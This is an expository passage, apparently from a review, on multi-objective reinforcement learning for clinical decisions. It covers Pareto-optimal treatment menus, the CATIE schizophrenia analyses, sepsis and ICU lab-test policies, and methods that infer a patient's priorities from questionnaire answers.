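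## Keeping survival, side effects and cost as separate goals

Whether researchers write a reward by hand or infer it from clinicians, the usual result is a single number. Somebody, or some fitting procedure, has then settled how much survival is worth in side effects before the program looks for a policy. The alternative is to keep the goals apart. The program receives a *reward vector*, which is a list with one number per goal:

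$$\mathbf{r}_t = \bigl(r_t^{\text{survival}},\; r_t^{\text{side effects}},\; r_t^{\text{cost}}\bigr)$$

Q-values become lists too. A program can rank a Q-value of 80 above one of 49, but it needs further instructions to rank (80, 30) against (60, 50). *Scalarisation* turns the list into one number, usually by a weighted sum. The score used earlier to compare plans A and B, survival minus $w$ times burden, is an example.

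Some policies can be compared without weighting the goals. If one policy does at least as well as another on every goal and better on at least one, it *dominates* the other, and nobody who cares only about these goals has a reason to pick the dominated policy. A policy that no other policy dominates is *Pareto-optimal*, and the set of all such policies is the *Pareto front*.

*TREX* (2026) sorts the methods by how many policies they learn. Single-policy methods fix the weights before learning. *Augmented Patient Preference Incorporated Reinforcement Learning (APP-RL)* (2026), a clinical example, combines efficacy and toxicity in a weighted sum using each patient's estimated preferences. Multi-policy methods learn policies for many weightings and leave the choice for later. The usual reason for the extra work, given in *Foundation Pareto Flow Policy for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*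 (2026), is that designers can seldom predict the preferred trade-off and it may change over time.

### A plan that no weighted sum selects

Suppose we add a third invented plan, plan C, which gives 76% survival with a burden of 0.5. It has better survival than plan B and a lower burden than plan A, so neither dominates it and it is Pareto-optimal.

| Plan | Survival | Burden | Score at $w$ = 0.05 | Score at $w$ = 0.12 | Score at $w$ = 0.20 |
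|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.7 | 0.765 | 0.716 | 0.660 |
| B | 0.74 | 0.2 | 0.730 | 0.716 | 0.700 |
| C | 0.76 | 0.5 | 0.735 | 0.700 | 0.660 |

Plan C scores higher than plan B only if $w$ is below 0.067, and higher than plan A only if $w$ is above 0.2. No value of $w$ meets both conditions, so a program that maximizes this score will never recommend plan C.

This happens because a weighted sum never ranks an option first if a mixture of other options can beat it. If a hospital gave plan A to half its patients and plan B to the other half, average survival would be 77% and average burden 0.45, both better than plan C. That may satisfy a hospital planner, but a single patient cannot have half of each plan. Someone who could not bear plan A might gladly accept plan C's burden of 0.5 for two more percentage points of survival than plan B offers.

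Lizotte and Laber (2016), in *Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes for Data-Driven Decision Support*, give a similar example. Two treatments score (1, 9) and (9, 1) on two goals, and a moderate one scores (4.9, 4.9). With any weights that add up to 1, the moderate treatment gets 4.9 and at least one of the extremes gets 5 or more. They argue that a decision aid should show all three.

Other formulas can select plan C. The Tchebycheff scalarisation scores each plan by its largest weighted shortfall from the best available result on any goal, and selects the plan with the lowest score. The best survival here is 0.80 and the lowest burden is 0.2. If survival shortfalls count ten times as much as burden shortfalls, plan A scores 0.5, plan B 0.6 and plan C 0.4, so plan C is selected. The same is true for any multiplier between 5 and 12.5.

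*A Single Deep Preference-Conditioned Policy for Learning Pareto Coverage Sets* (Kubo, Nakanishi and Ishii, 2026) uses a smoothed version of this formula and proves, under mild conditions, that each preference leads to exactly one Pareto-optimal result and that a small change in preference changes the result only a little. That would reassure a clinician who adjusts the weights. But the paper's mathematics allows policies that choose at random, and a policy that gave plan A to 55% of patients and plan B to the rest would have a largest shortfall of under 0.28. So a non-linear formula protects the moderate plan only if the designer also rules out assigning treatments at random.

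### Choosing drugs in the CATIE trial

Lizotte, Bowling and Murphy (2012), in *Linear Fitted-Q Iteration with Multiple Reward Functions*, developed a method that finds the best policy for every possible weighted sum at once. With two goals the reward is

$$r = (1-\delta)\,r_0 + \delta\,r_1$$

where $\delta$ runs from 0 (only the first goal matters) to 1 (only the second does). At the last decision, each treatment's Q-value is a straight line in $\delta$. In one of their illustrations, four treatments have values of (0.8, 0.2), (0.5, 0.6), (0.2, 0.7) and (0.3, 0.4) on the two goals. The treatment with (0.8, 0.2) has the highest line up to $\delta$ = 0.43, the one with (0.5, 0.6) from there to 0.75, and the one with (0.2, 0.7) beyond that. The treatment with (0.3, 0.4) is never best. The program stores the points where the best treatment changes, then works backwards to earlier decisions, using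 regression to estimate what each treatment leads to if the same $\delta$ governs the later choices.

They applied it to CATIE, an 18-month trial of antipsychotic drugs for schizophrenia. Most patients began on one of five drugs chosen at random. Those who stopped because the drug did not work or they could not tolerate it moved to a second phase with another random assignment, which limits confounding. The three goals were fewer symptoms, less weight gain and better quality of life, each measured as a percentile of the patients' scores at the start of the trial.

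For a patient with symptoms at the middle of the range, the analysis favoured these drugs:

| Decision | Less weight on weight gain | Intermediate | More weight on weight gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| First drug | Olanzapine | No third option | Ziprasidone |
| After a drug that did not work | Clozapine | No third option | Olanzapine, risperidone or quetiapine |
| After a drug the patient could not tolerate | Olanzapine | Risperidone | Ziprasidone |

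A decision-maker therefore sees the range of preferences for which each drug is the best choice. *Efficient RL with Multiple Reward Functions for Randomized Clinical Trial Analysis*, a poster by Lizotte, Bowling and Murphy about an earlier version of the method, suggests telling a patient to take a certain treatment if they are willing to give up as many as seven points of symptom relief for one point of better functioning. A patient can judge that trade-off more easily than they can give a value for $\delta$, which would be 0.875. The display also shows when a preference is close to the point where the best drug changes, so that cost or the dosing schedule can reasonably decide.

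In the second phase, the importance given to weight gain usually determined the choice of drug, regardless of the relative importance of symptoms and quality of life. Lizotte and colleagues suspect that treatments which control symptoms also improve quality of life. If so, a clinician can skip the hard question of how to weigh one against the other without affecting the choice of treatment.

The results depend on the units. An even split, $\delta$ = 0.5, means that one percentile of symptoms is worth one percentile of weight. When Lizotte and colleagues multiplied the weight-gain reward by 50, the drugs kept their order, but two of the three ranges shrank to narrow bands near zero. A switching point at 0.5 would move to about 0.02, and a user might conclude that hardly anybody should take olanzapine or risperidone. The published analysis also gives no margins of error and does not correct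 for missing data. After a first drug failed, clozapine did best over most of the range, although doctors regard it as a last resort because it is much more toxic than the others. No goal in the analysis measures toxicity directly, which may partly explain why clozapine did so well.

Lizotte and colleagues assumed that preferences are linear and stay fixed. Lizotte and Laber dropped both assumptions, because a patient who has lived with a drug's side effects may weigh them differently at the next decision. Their program keeps a list of Q-values for each treatment and returns a menu of treatments. The value of a first drug depends on which drug the patient will choose next, and the patient's future preferences are unknown. For patients who could not tolerate their first drug, more than $10^{124}$ second-phase policies always chose from the menu, so the program kept only the 1,213 that a linear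 formula could have produced.

Lizotte and Laber compared several rules for building the first-phase menu, using symptoms and weight gain in 1,460 patients:

| A drug is on the menu if | Average number offered, out of five |
|---|---|
| some fixed weighted sum favours it | 2.26 |
| it is Pareto-optimal for at least one future policy | 4.14 |
| the same, but ignoring small differences and removing bad bargains | 4.30 |
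| no drug clearly dominates it, whatever the future policy | 2.56 |

A difference under 2.5 percentile points counts as small. A drug is a bad bargain if, compared with another, it gains less than that on one goal and loses more than that on the other. Because small differences are ignored, a drug that is only slightly worse than another on both goals remains an option, which helps if the patient is allergic to the better one.

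The Pareto rule keeps moderate drugs that weighted sums discard, but it offers an average of 4.14 drugs out of five, which gives little guidance. For about a third of the patients' recorded conditions, it eliminated no drugs. The stricter rule in the last row offers fewer drugs, and any of them remains a sound first choice even if the patient's priorities change, provided later choices also come from the menu.

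### Removing poor treatments before optimising survival

Shirali, Schubert and Alaa (2023), in *Pruning the Way to Reliable Policies*, use several goals for a more limited purpose. They treat survival as the real aim in sepsis, and the SOFA score and lactate as noisy signs of progress. Combining all three in a weighted sum can make the policy much worse. In a sepsis simulator, raising the weight on intermediate rewards from 0.1 to 1 cut the policy's return from 2 to −8, below the return from training on survival alone.

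In the first stage of their method, the program learns Q-values for five rewards: 90-day survival and the changes in SOFA and lactate over one and two time steps. It then draws many random weightings of these rewards, picks a treatment under each, and removes every treatment it never picked. In the second stage, it chooses among the remaining treatments using only the survival reward of ±100.

They tested it on 20,912 intensive care stays, with the usual 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor. Moderate pruning left an average of 11.6 treatments per state, which included the clinician's choice 83% of the time. Strict pruning left an average of 4.1, which included the clinician's choice 49% of the time. The table gives estimated values with standard errors over ten training runs.

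| Policy | Estimated value | Agreement with clinicians |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians' own treatment | 51.9 | |
| Best policy with no pruning | 35 ± 21 | 18.6% |
| Best policy limited to treatments clinicians commonly gave | 51 ± 22 | 42.8% |
| Moderate pruning | 41 ± 15 | 15.6% |
| Strict pruning | 66 ± 19 | 22.1% |

Without discounting, a value of 66 corresponds to 83% survival and 51.9 to 76%. That would be a large improvement, but the gap is smaller than one standard error. The evidence that pruning helps the learning algorithm is stronger than the evidence that it beats clinicians.

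Survival also influences the policy less than the two-stage design suggests. In the simulator, the random weightings came from a distribution with a parameter of 1 for survival and 10 for each intermediate reward, and Shirali and colleagues describe their settings for the hospital records as largely analogous. With four intermediate rewards, survival would then have about 2.4% of the weight on average during pruning. A treatment that is best for survival but looks poor on SOFA and lactate could be pruned before the survival stage begins.

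The method mostly removed extreme doses and combinations such as little fluid with a lot of vasopressor, which Shirali and colleagues call incoherent. But clinicians disagree about the right balance between fluid and vasopressors, and the SOFA score rises with the vasopressor dose by definition. Removing the combination favors one side of that dispute before the program has compared how many lives each treatment saves.

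### A threshold for each goal

Blood tests in intensive care guide treatment, but they cost money, and frequent sampling contributes to anaemia. Cheng, Prasad and Engelhardt (2018), in *An Optimal Policy for Patient Laboratory Tests in Intensive Care Units*, trained a policy on 3,636 admissions and tested it on 2,424. Each hour it decides whether to order each of four tests: white cell count, lactate, and two measures of kidney function. The reward vector has four parts:

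- *Deterioration* gives a point for ordering a test when the predicted SOFA score has risen by at least two.
- *Treatment* gives a point for each kind of treatment, such as antibiotics or dialysis, that starts in the hour after a test.
- *Information* grows with the gap between the last measured value and the value a statistical model now predicts.
- *Cost* is $e^{-\Delta/6}$, where $\Delta$ is the number of hours since the last such test. Repeating a test after one hour costs 0.85, and after a day 0.02.

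Cheng and colleagues do not add these up. The policy orders a test only if, for every goal $d$,

$$Q_d(\text{no test}) < Q_d(\text{test}) + \varepsilon_d$$

The threshold $\varepsilon_d$ is the largest loss on goal $d$ that the clinician will tolerate. A negative threshold means the goal must improve. Suppose a test would add 0.4 to the information goal and take 0.3 from the cost goal. With a cost threshold of 0.2, the policy would not order the test, even if the information gain were ten times as large. With a cost threshold of 0.4, it would order the test if the test also met the thresholds for the other goals. If the goals were combined in a weighted sum, a large enough information gain could outweigh any loss on the cost goal.

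Clinicians might find this a natural way to state priorities, but the study did not ask them for any. Cheng and colleagues tuned only the cost threshold, until the policy ordered about as many tests as clinicians had ordered in the training data. The priority given to cost therefore came from a volume of testing that the researchers consider excessive.

They report that the policy recommended 44% fewer white cell counts than clinicians ordered in the test set (12,358 against 22,172) and 27% fewer lactate tests. But before counting, they kept only the first recommendation in each run, unless a clinician had ordered a test in between. Since they had tuned the policy to match the clinicians' total, much of the reduction probably comes from this counting rule. The recommended tests also came earlier than the clinicians' tests. White cell counts came on average 13.2 hours before treatment started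 instead of 9.1, and lactate tests 15.9 hours before instead of 14.4. An earlier test helps only if its result would already have suggested the treatment.

*Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* raises two objections. The first is that the SOFA goal wrongly penalizes frequent testing of very ill patients. This seems to be a misreading, because the published formula gives a bonus for testing when the score rises. The second, more damaging objection is that random policies often scored above the clinicians in the evaluation, and even one that ordered tests 1% of the time seemed to gather more information than the clinicians did. The same estimator's high scores for the learned policy are therefore weak evidence that the policy is good.

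### Survival against length of stay

Bansal and Sharma (2025), in *Benchmarking Offline Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning in Critical Care*, asked whether one adjustable policy could replace several fixed ones. Using MIMIC-IV, they compared three baselines with three methods that take the weights on survival and length of stay as an input. Of the baselines, behaviour cloning copies clinicians, while CQL and DDQN are versions of Q-learning trained with equal weights on the two goals. They scored all six methods with importance sampling and with fitted Q evaluation, which learns the policy's Q-values from the records. The column headings show the weight on survival.

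| Method | Importance sampling, 0.2 | 0.5 | 1.0 | Fitted Q evaluation, 0.2 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEDA DT (adjustable) | 0.746 | 0.881 | 0.913 | 0.612 | 0.575 | 0.529 |
| Conditioned CPQL (adjustable) | 0.857 | 0.714 | 0.707 | 0.292 | 0.323 | 0.352 |
| Adaptive CPQL (adjustable) | 0.820 | 0.874 | 0.760 | 0.337 | 0.255 | 0.325 |
| Behaviour cloning | 0.733 | 0.475 | 0.045 | 0.587 | 0.565 | 0.529 |
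| CQL | 0.883 | 0.883 | 0.883 | 0.572 | 0.546 | 0.502 |
| DDQN | 0.664 | 0.664 | 0.664 | 0.569 | 0.571 | 0.574 |

Bansal and Sharma conclude that PEDA DT, an adjustable policy that uses the same kind of neural network as language models, is more flexible than the fixed baselines. Under fitted Q evaluation, it scores highest for survival weights from 0.1 to 0.7, though its lead is tiny from 0.5 upwards, and DDQN scores highest from 0.8 upwards. When only survival counts, PEDA DT scores the same as copying clinicians and lower than a fixed policy trained to weight survival and length of stay equally, although an adjustable policy should have an advantage at that setting.

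Importance sampling favours PEDA DT at high survival weights, but the confidence interval for its score of 0.913 is 0.621 wide. The CQL figures are also suspicious. A fixed policy's score should change linearly with the weights, from its value on one goal to its value on the other, as it does for behaviour cloning. CQL scores 0.883 at all eleven weightings, which requires identical values on both goals, but fitted Q evaluation estimates those values at 0.502 and 0.590. The benchmark therefore gives hospitals little reason to prefer either kind of policy.

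It also leaves open who gains from a shorter stay. Bansal and Sharma describe length of stay as a burden on hospital resources. Patients usually want to go home too, and a free bed may help someone waiting for one. These interests conflict when a patient would be a little safer staying two more days. A stay can also be short because the patient died, and Bansal and Sharma give no formula showing how deaths affect the goal of shorter stays. The Dutch ventilator study described earlier used length of stay as a proxy for patients' quality of life, so the same measure can represent the hospital's interest in one study and the patient's in another.

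A conflict between goals is visible only if the designer has separated them. The cost term in the laboratory study covers both the price of a test and the discomfort of giving blood, so one threshold applies to both. When length of stay is one of the goals, a clinician who lowers the weight from 0.8 to 0.5 may be reducing this patient's chance of survival to benefit the next patient. The clinician should at least know that before changing the weight, and a hospital may prefer a hard limit on how much of a patient's chance of survival anyone can trade away.

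### Whether a menu only moves the choice to the bedside

Someone still has to choose among the treatment options. Keeping the goals separate can seem to just pass the value judgement from researchers to a busy clinician and a frightened patient, who have less time to think about it. A clinician can also steer the patient by describing one option more warmly than another.

In reply, Lizotte and colleagues point out that questioning the patient to find the right weights also takes up the patient's time. The system then recommends one drug without showing how close the decision was. With their display, the patient spends that time looking at what each preference leads to. The analysis can also show that a choice is easier than it seems. After a first drug failed, a patient in CATIE only needed to know whether avoiding weight gain mattered a great deal, not its exact weight. The patient will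 also live with the consequences, which is a good reason to move the decision closer to the patient even if the conditions for making it are worse.

The reply does not remove the researcher's influence, because someone still has to choose the goals, their units and the rule for leaving options out. In CATIE, changing the rule alone raised the average number of drugs offered from 2.26 to 4.30. Lizotte and Laber accept that this choice is subjective, and recommend whichever acceptable rule offers more options. That suits a patient with a long illness, who has time to consider and can change course later, but it works less well in intensive care, where a sedated patient may need 18 decisions in 72 hours. There, a family and a clinician could realistically agree on priorities once and revisit them when the patient's condition changes.

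A menu of treatments becomes less useful as the list of goals grows. *Targeted Active Learning for Preference-Based Treatment Effects on Multivariate Outcomes* (Giordani, Even and colleagues, 2026) uses data from a Parkinson's disease cohort that recorded 13 outcomes. If those outcomes were unrelated, one treatment would beat another on all of them about once in 8,192 comparisons, so the Pareto rule would remove almost nothing. Real outcomes tend to move together, so the rule removes more in practice, but narrowing the menu still requires knowing what the patient cares about. Giordani and colleagues therefore ask about the comparisons whose answers would most reduce uncertainty about the best treatment.

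## Putting the patient's own priorities into the reward

Few patients could say how much weight a formula should give to side effects. In *Precision Medicine*, Kosorok, Freeman and Leete (2021) rule out letting patients set such weights directly, because they would need special training. Statisticians have instead tried to infer each patient's weight from answers to ordinary questions, such as how the patient feels about taking medicine.

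### From answers to a weight

Two hypothetical patients, Ana and Ben, have identical medical records and face the earlier choice between plan A (80% survival, burden 0.7) and plan B (74% survival, burden 0.2). Ana's weight on burden, $w$, is 0.05, and Ben's is 0.3. Plan A is therefore better for Ana, and plan B is better for Ben.

The methods in this line of work give each patient a hidden number $H$ and score a treatment by a weighted sum:

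$$U = \Phi(H)\,F + \bigl(1-\Phi(H)\bigr)\,S$$

$F$ is efficacy, and $S$ is a toxicity score on which higher is better. $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the normal distribution, which turns any number into a weight between 0 and 1. Researchers also use $\Phi$ for the shaping potential, which is unrelated. A patient with $H = 0$ weights the two outcomes equally, and a patient with a higher $H$ cares more about efficacy.

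If $F$ is survival and $S$ is 1 minus the burden, this is the earlier score in another form, with $w = (1-\Phi(H))/\Phi(H)$:

| | $w$ | $\Phi(H)$ | $H$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.05 | 0.95 | 1.67 |
| Point where plans A and B are equal | 0.12 | 0.89 | 1.24 |
| Ben | 0.30 | 0.77 | 0.74 |

Nobody can observe $H$, so the program infers it with an item-response model, a tool that examiners use to estimate ability from test answers. For question $j$, the probability of a "yes" is

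$$P(W_j = 1 \mid H) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\alpha_j + \beta_j H)}}$$

The constant $\alpha_j$ sets how common a "yes" is, and $\beta_j$ sets how strongly the answer depends on $H$. One question in the simulations of *Augmented Patient Preference Incorporated Reinforcement Learning (APP-RL)* has $\alpha = -1.64$ and $\beta = 2.35$. Ana would say yes 91% of the time and Ben 52%, so the answer helps to tell them apart. Another question has $\alpha = 0.42$ and $\beta = 0.16$. Ana would say yes 67% of the time and Ben 63%, so the answer barely helps. The program estimates the constants from everybody's answers, then finds the range of $H$ that fits each patient's own answers.

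That range can be wide. With the ten yes-or-no questions in the same simulation, the usual formula gives a standard error of about 0.7 for a patient near the point where plans A and B are equal. Ana and Ben differ by only 0.93, so ten questions would often fail to distinguish them.

### One decision between two drugs

Butler, Laber and colleagues (2018), in *Incorporating Patient Preferences into Estimation of Optimal Individualized Treatment Rules*, introduced this approach for a single choice between two treatments. They relied on the usual causal assumptions of consistency, positivity and no unmeasured confounding, and also assumed that, given a patient's record and answers, $H$ carries no further information about which treatment the patient received or how it turned out. The program can then estimate the expected weight and the expected outcomes separately and multiply them.

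Kosorok and colleagues explain that Butler's group proved a weighted sum of two outcomes can represent the preference of any patient who never prefers a treatment that is worse on both. If one treatment is better on both outcomes, every weight selects it. Otherwise each treatment is better on one outcome, and some weight selects whichever the patient prefers. The argument depends on having only two treatments. With three, a patient may reasonably want the moderate plan C from the previous section, which no weighted sum selects. Later methods kept the weighted sum but allowed more treatments, so the proof no longer justifies using it.

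Butler's group also proved that as the number of patients grows, the rule learned from a fixed questionnaire approaches the best rule that the answers allow. If the number of questions grows too, the learned rule approaches the one that someone who knew every patient's true preference would use. Real questionnaires are short, so in practice the questions limit how good the learned rule can be, even with many patients.

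They applied the method to the first phase of CATIE, the schizophrenia trial, using nine of the ten questions from the Drug Attitude Inventory questionnaire. The two outcomes were a standard symptom score and a count of side effects and adverse events. The newer "atypical" drugs tended to do better on symptoms and the older drug perphenazine on side effects, and the preference-weighted rule fell in between. This is the only analysis of real patients among the four methods described here, and it shows what the rule recommends but not whether patients would be happier with it.

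To reduce the comparison to two treatments, the analysis treated the four atypical drugs as one. That group includes olanzapine and ziprasidone, so the analysis could not compare them. In the analysis by Lizotte and colleagues, the choice between those two drugs depended on weight gain.

### Length of life against quality of life

*Survival Augmented Patient Preference Incorporated Reinforcement Learning to Evaluate Tailoring Variables* (2021) presents SAPP-Q-Learning, which covers two decisions and trades length of life against its quality. If $L$ is the time a patient lives and $q$ the average quality of that time, from 0 to 1, the reward at each stage is

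$$R = qL + \bigl(1-\Phi(H)\bigr)(L - qL)$$

Here a higher $H$ means the patient cares more about quality. At $\Phi(H) = 0$ every day counts in full, and at $\Phi(H) = 1$ each day counts only in proportion to its quality. Suppose one treatment offers 300 days at a quality of 0.6 and another offers 260 days at 0.8. The first treatment scores higher until $\Phi(H)$ reaches about 0.59. No value of $H$ makes an extra day count against a treatment, so the formula cannot represent a patient who regards some states as worse than death.

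Survival studies also lose track of some patients before they die. SAPP-Q-Learning learns from the patients with complete records and gives more weight to those who resemble patients who often drop out. A patient with a 70% chance of having a complete record counts as 1/0.7, or about 1.4 patients. This works only if dropping out is unrelated to survival after accounting for the patient's record and answers. The method also assumes that nobody dies during the first stage, which its designers consider reasonable for diseases such as diabetes or chronic kidney disease.

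The results for SAPP-Q-Learning all come from simulations of 500 or 1,000 patients, with 15% or 30% lost to follow-up. About half the patients would live longer on one second-stage treatment but have a better quality of life on the other. The method chose correctly at both stages for over 78% of patients in one scenario and for 61% to 65% in another, compared with 25% by guessing. In the second scenario, about three-quarters of patients did similarly well on either second-stage treatment, so many of the mistakes would have made little difference. The method also produces confidence intervals for the characteristics that guide the choice. These can show when the data do not favour either treatment, so the patient can decide on other grounds.

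### More outcomes and more decisions

*Latent Utility Q-Learning for Preference-Adaptive Dynamic Treatment Regimes* (Zitovsky, Zou and colleagues, 2023) allows any number of outcomes and decisions. Each patient has a set of hidden weights on the outcomes, which add up to 1 and stay fixed throughout. The program can estimate these weights from the patient's rankings, satisfaction ratings or choices between scenarios, and it refines the estimate as more answers arrive.

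They tested the method in a simulator modelled on BEST, a trial in chronic back pain that plans to enrol at least 600 patients and randomises most of them twice. The simulated patients answered 12 questions that each offered two scenarios, ranked three outcomes and rated their satisfaction from 1 to 7. The table shows each policy's average improvement over the trial's own treatment assignments across 400 runs, in points on the 0-to-10 scale used for each outcome.

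| Policy learned from | 300 patients | 600 | 1,200 | 2,400 | 4,800 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True preferences | 0.169 | 0.190 | 0.202 | 0.225 | 0.303 |
| Estimated preferences (Latent Utility Q-Learning) | 0.155 | 0.177 | 0.189 | 0.213 | 0.288 |
| Equal weights for everyone | 0.148 | 0.171 | 0.180 | 0.203 | 0.277 |
| Final satisfaction rating only | 0.076 | 0.116 | 0.153 | 0.203 | 0.341 |

With 600 patients, estimating preferences improved on equal weights by 0.006 points. Even perfect knowledge of preferences would have added only 0.019, so the method captured about a third of the possible gain. A clinic would have to decide whether this gain justifies the extra questions. The benefit could be larger where treatments differ more sharply or patients' preferences vary more.

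The satisfaction policy did worst in small samples and best in the largest one, with 4,800 patients, where it beat even the policy given the true preferences. Zitovsky and colleagues describe the known-preference policy as the best, which is not true at that sample size. In the simulator, satisfaction depends directly on the preference-weighted outcome, so a large enough sample of ratings can replace the questionnaire. Real ratings also reflect factors such as waiting times and the doctor's manner.

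Zitovsky and colleagues also address what to do when a patient's answers leave her preferences unclear. Suppose the answers imply a 60% chance that her preferences are like Ana's and a 40% chance that they are like Ben's. The standard policy uses the average weight, which gives plan B. A "modal" policy picks the treatment most likely to be the patient's own best, which is plan A. A "robust" policy picks the plan with the highest worst-case score across the plausible range of preferences, which is plan B if that range includes both Ana's and Ben's. They prove limits on how much average utility the modal and robust policies can lose, but choosing among the three policies requires another value judgement, even after the patient has answered every question.

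### When patients with different priorities share a rule

APP-RL extends the approach to several stages with more than two treatments, and lets preferences change between stages. Patients fill in a questionnaire before each decision, with two or more possible answers per question. The program uses the estimated weights to combine each patient's efficacy and toxicity into one reward, then grows a decision tree for each stage, starting with the last. Each tree splits patients by simple criteria, such as whether they are over 65, and assigns the same treatment to everyone who ends up on the same branch.

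The splits use medical characteristics, not questionnaire answers. Ana and Ben have the same characteristics, so they share a branch, and the tree gives both the treatment with the higher average reward. Their average weight is (0.05 + 0.3)/2 = 0.175:

| Plan | Ana's score ($w$ = 0.05) | Ben's score ($w$ = 0.3) | Score at the average weight (0.175) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.765 | 0.590 | 0.678 |
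| B | 0.730 | 0.680 | 0.705 |

Ana and Ben both get plan B, although Ana answered the questionnaire as carefully as Ben. APP-RL averages $\Phi(H)$ instead of $w$, which is equivalent to using $w$ = 0.16 and also gives them both plan B. The branch would get plan A only if patients like Ana made up roughly 70% of it. If 60% of patients preferred plan A, everyone would still get plan B, because Ben's preference is further from the switching point than Ana's.

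The methods of Butler's and Zitovsky's groups avoid this problem because they use each patient's own estimated weight to choose the treatment. APP-RL could do something similar by letting the tree split on the estimated weight. Otherwise, it can separate patients by preference only where preferences correlate with a medical characteristic. If older patients tended to care more about side effects, for example, a split on age would mean treating each patient according to the typical preference of their age group.

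The published single-stage simulations could not reveal the problem, because the correct treatment depended only on medical characteristics. The simulator adjusted the outcomes so that the correct treatment was better by the same amount whatever the patient's preference. In the test with two treatments, APP-RL chose correctly for 87.1% of patients after learning from 300 people and 96.6% after learning from 1,000, compared with 70.6% and 77.3% for Butler's method. Part of APP-RL's lead comes from the set-up, since the correct rule was itself a tree and Butler's method fitted straight-line relationships.

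In the two-stage test, the best second treatment depended partly on how well the first stage had gone, as measured by the patient's own weights, so preferences did affect the correct answer. With 1,000 patients and three treatments per stage, APP-RL found both correct treatments for 90% to 92% of patients when the correct rule was a tree and 82% to 83% when it was not, compared with 11% for guessing.

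### Whether the answers measure what the patient wants

An item-response model explains a set of answers by one hidden trait, but the researcher has to decide what that trait is. The questions in the Drug Attitude Inventory are about attitudes to medication, and someone who distrusts psychiatric drugs may score low without having any view on how much symptom relief would make a side effect acceptable.

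Even if the trait is the right one, the answers only rank patients on it. The formula turns that ranking into weights by assuming that a patient with $H = 0$ values one unit of efficacy as much as one unit of the toxicity score. With the survival and burden scales used for plans A and B, $H = 0$ means $w = 1$, so this patient would give up a 100% chance of survival to go from the heaviest burden to none, which few people would agree to. Researchers can avoid such results by rescaling the outcomes, but then their choice of scale sets the typical patient's trade-off, and the questionnaire only adjusts it up or down.

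Questions that offer explicit trade-offs measure the weight more directly. In a discrete-choice experiment, people choose repeatedly between two treatments described by a few features, and a statistical model estimates how much each feature matters to them. *Participatory-informed preference optimization (PiPrO)* (Templin, Song and colleagues, 2026) cites one about cholesterol-lowering drugs. Patients cared most about avoiding liver damage, followed by how they took the drug and how often. Health providers ranked how and how often the drug was taken last among the six features, so an average over both groups would not describe either one.

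Such experiments can still miss a person's own preference. In *Patients' Preferences Related to Benefits, Risks, and Formulations of Schizophrenia Treatment*, people with schizophrenia chose which treatment was better for "Pat", a hypothetical patient. Choosing for someone else may be easier and less distressing, but people may recommend a drug to Pat that they would refuse for themselves. Zitovsky and colleagues add that culture, region and income influence reported preferences, so a model fitted in one population may infer the wrong preferences from the same answers in another.

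A program does not always need a precise weight. *Inverse Preference Elicitation for Dynamic Treatment Regimes* works with ranges of preferences in the CATIE data, much as Lizotte and colleagues did. For plans A and B, it would be enough to ask whether the patient would give up six percentage points of survival to reduce the burden from 0.7 to 0.2. The answer shows whether $w$ is above or below 0.12, which determines the better plan for that patient.

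### Whether preferences stay put and stay separate from outcomes

A single questionnaire at the start of treatment is enough only if the patient's priorities stay the same throughout. APP-RL's designers describe a student with epilepsy who accepts a higher risk of seizures, and gives up driving, to think more clearly. After moving to the suburbs, the student needs to drive and now puts seizure control ahead of clear thinking. Butler (2016), in *Using Patient Preferences to Estimate Optimal Treatment Strategies for Competing Outcomes*, had already proposed updating the estimated preference at each stage, taking into account the patient's satisfaction with earlier results.

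Updating also creates a problem if treatment can change what patients want. Suppose the second stage will bring an efficacy of 0.8 and a toxicity score of 0.3 whichever treatment comes first. A patient who weights them equally gets a utility of 0.55. If the first treatment leaves the patient putting 90% of the weight on efficacy, the same outcomes yield 0.75. APP-RL calculates each stage's reward from the patient's preferences at that stage and adds up the results, so the first treatment would get credit for changing the patient's preferences without improving their health. Keeping the original weights removes that incentive, but it would also hold the student to a choice that no longer fits. Zitovsky and colleagues recommend questionnaires that capture lasting trade-offs instead of passing satisfaction, which helps with changes in mood but not with a real change of priorities.

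All four methods also assume that preferences are unrelated to outcomes once the record and answers are taken into account. A randomised trial ensures that preferences do not affect which treatment a patient is assigned, but they may still affect what follows. For example, patients who hate side effects may skip doses, which makes the drug work less well for them.

For example, suppose that among patients with the same answers, half give efficacy a weight of 0.9 and take every dose, so the drug's efficacy for them is 0.8. The other half give it a weight of 0.5 and skip doses, so its efficacy for them is 0.4. Multiplying the average weight (0.7) by the average efficacy (0.6) gives 0.42, but multiplying weight by efficacy for each patient and then averaging gives the true value, 0.46. The method therefore undervalues the drug's efficacy in this group. More detailed questions reduce the error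 by separating the two halves, and asking about missed doses would also help.

### Patients who cannot answer

A sedated patient in intensive care cannot fill in a questionnaire. Zitovsky and colleagues point out that their method still works if some stages have no answers, since it keeps its existing estimate. Before planned surgery, a hospital could therefore ask patients about their priorities and use the answers during intensive care, as long as those priorities would stay the same after a week on a ventilator. For a patient who arrives unconscious, the method has only its starting assumption about the whole population, so it uses the average person's weight. If half the population were like Ana and half like Ben, every such patient would get plan B.

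The *Patient Preference Predictor* would refine that average. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* reports that Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed it in 2014, based on evidence that treatment preferences correlate with characteristics such as age, education, marital status and religion. A large survey would record these characteristics and people's choices in imagined medical situations, and a statistical model would estimate what an incapacitated patient would most likely have chosen. This has the same averaging problem, but within smaller groups. A religious patient who disagrees with most of her congregation would get the congregation's preference, and her incapacity would make it hard for her to object.

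A relative may know about that disagreement, but asking a relative changes what the questionnaire measures. When a daughter answers for her father, the item-response model treats her answers as his. If her own hopes and fears shift all the answers in the same direction, extra questions will give a more precise estimate of what she believes or wants for him without correcting the bias. A better model would include separate terms for the patient and the relative, but fitting it would require data from patient-relative pairs in which both answered while the patient still could.

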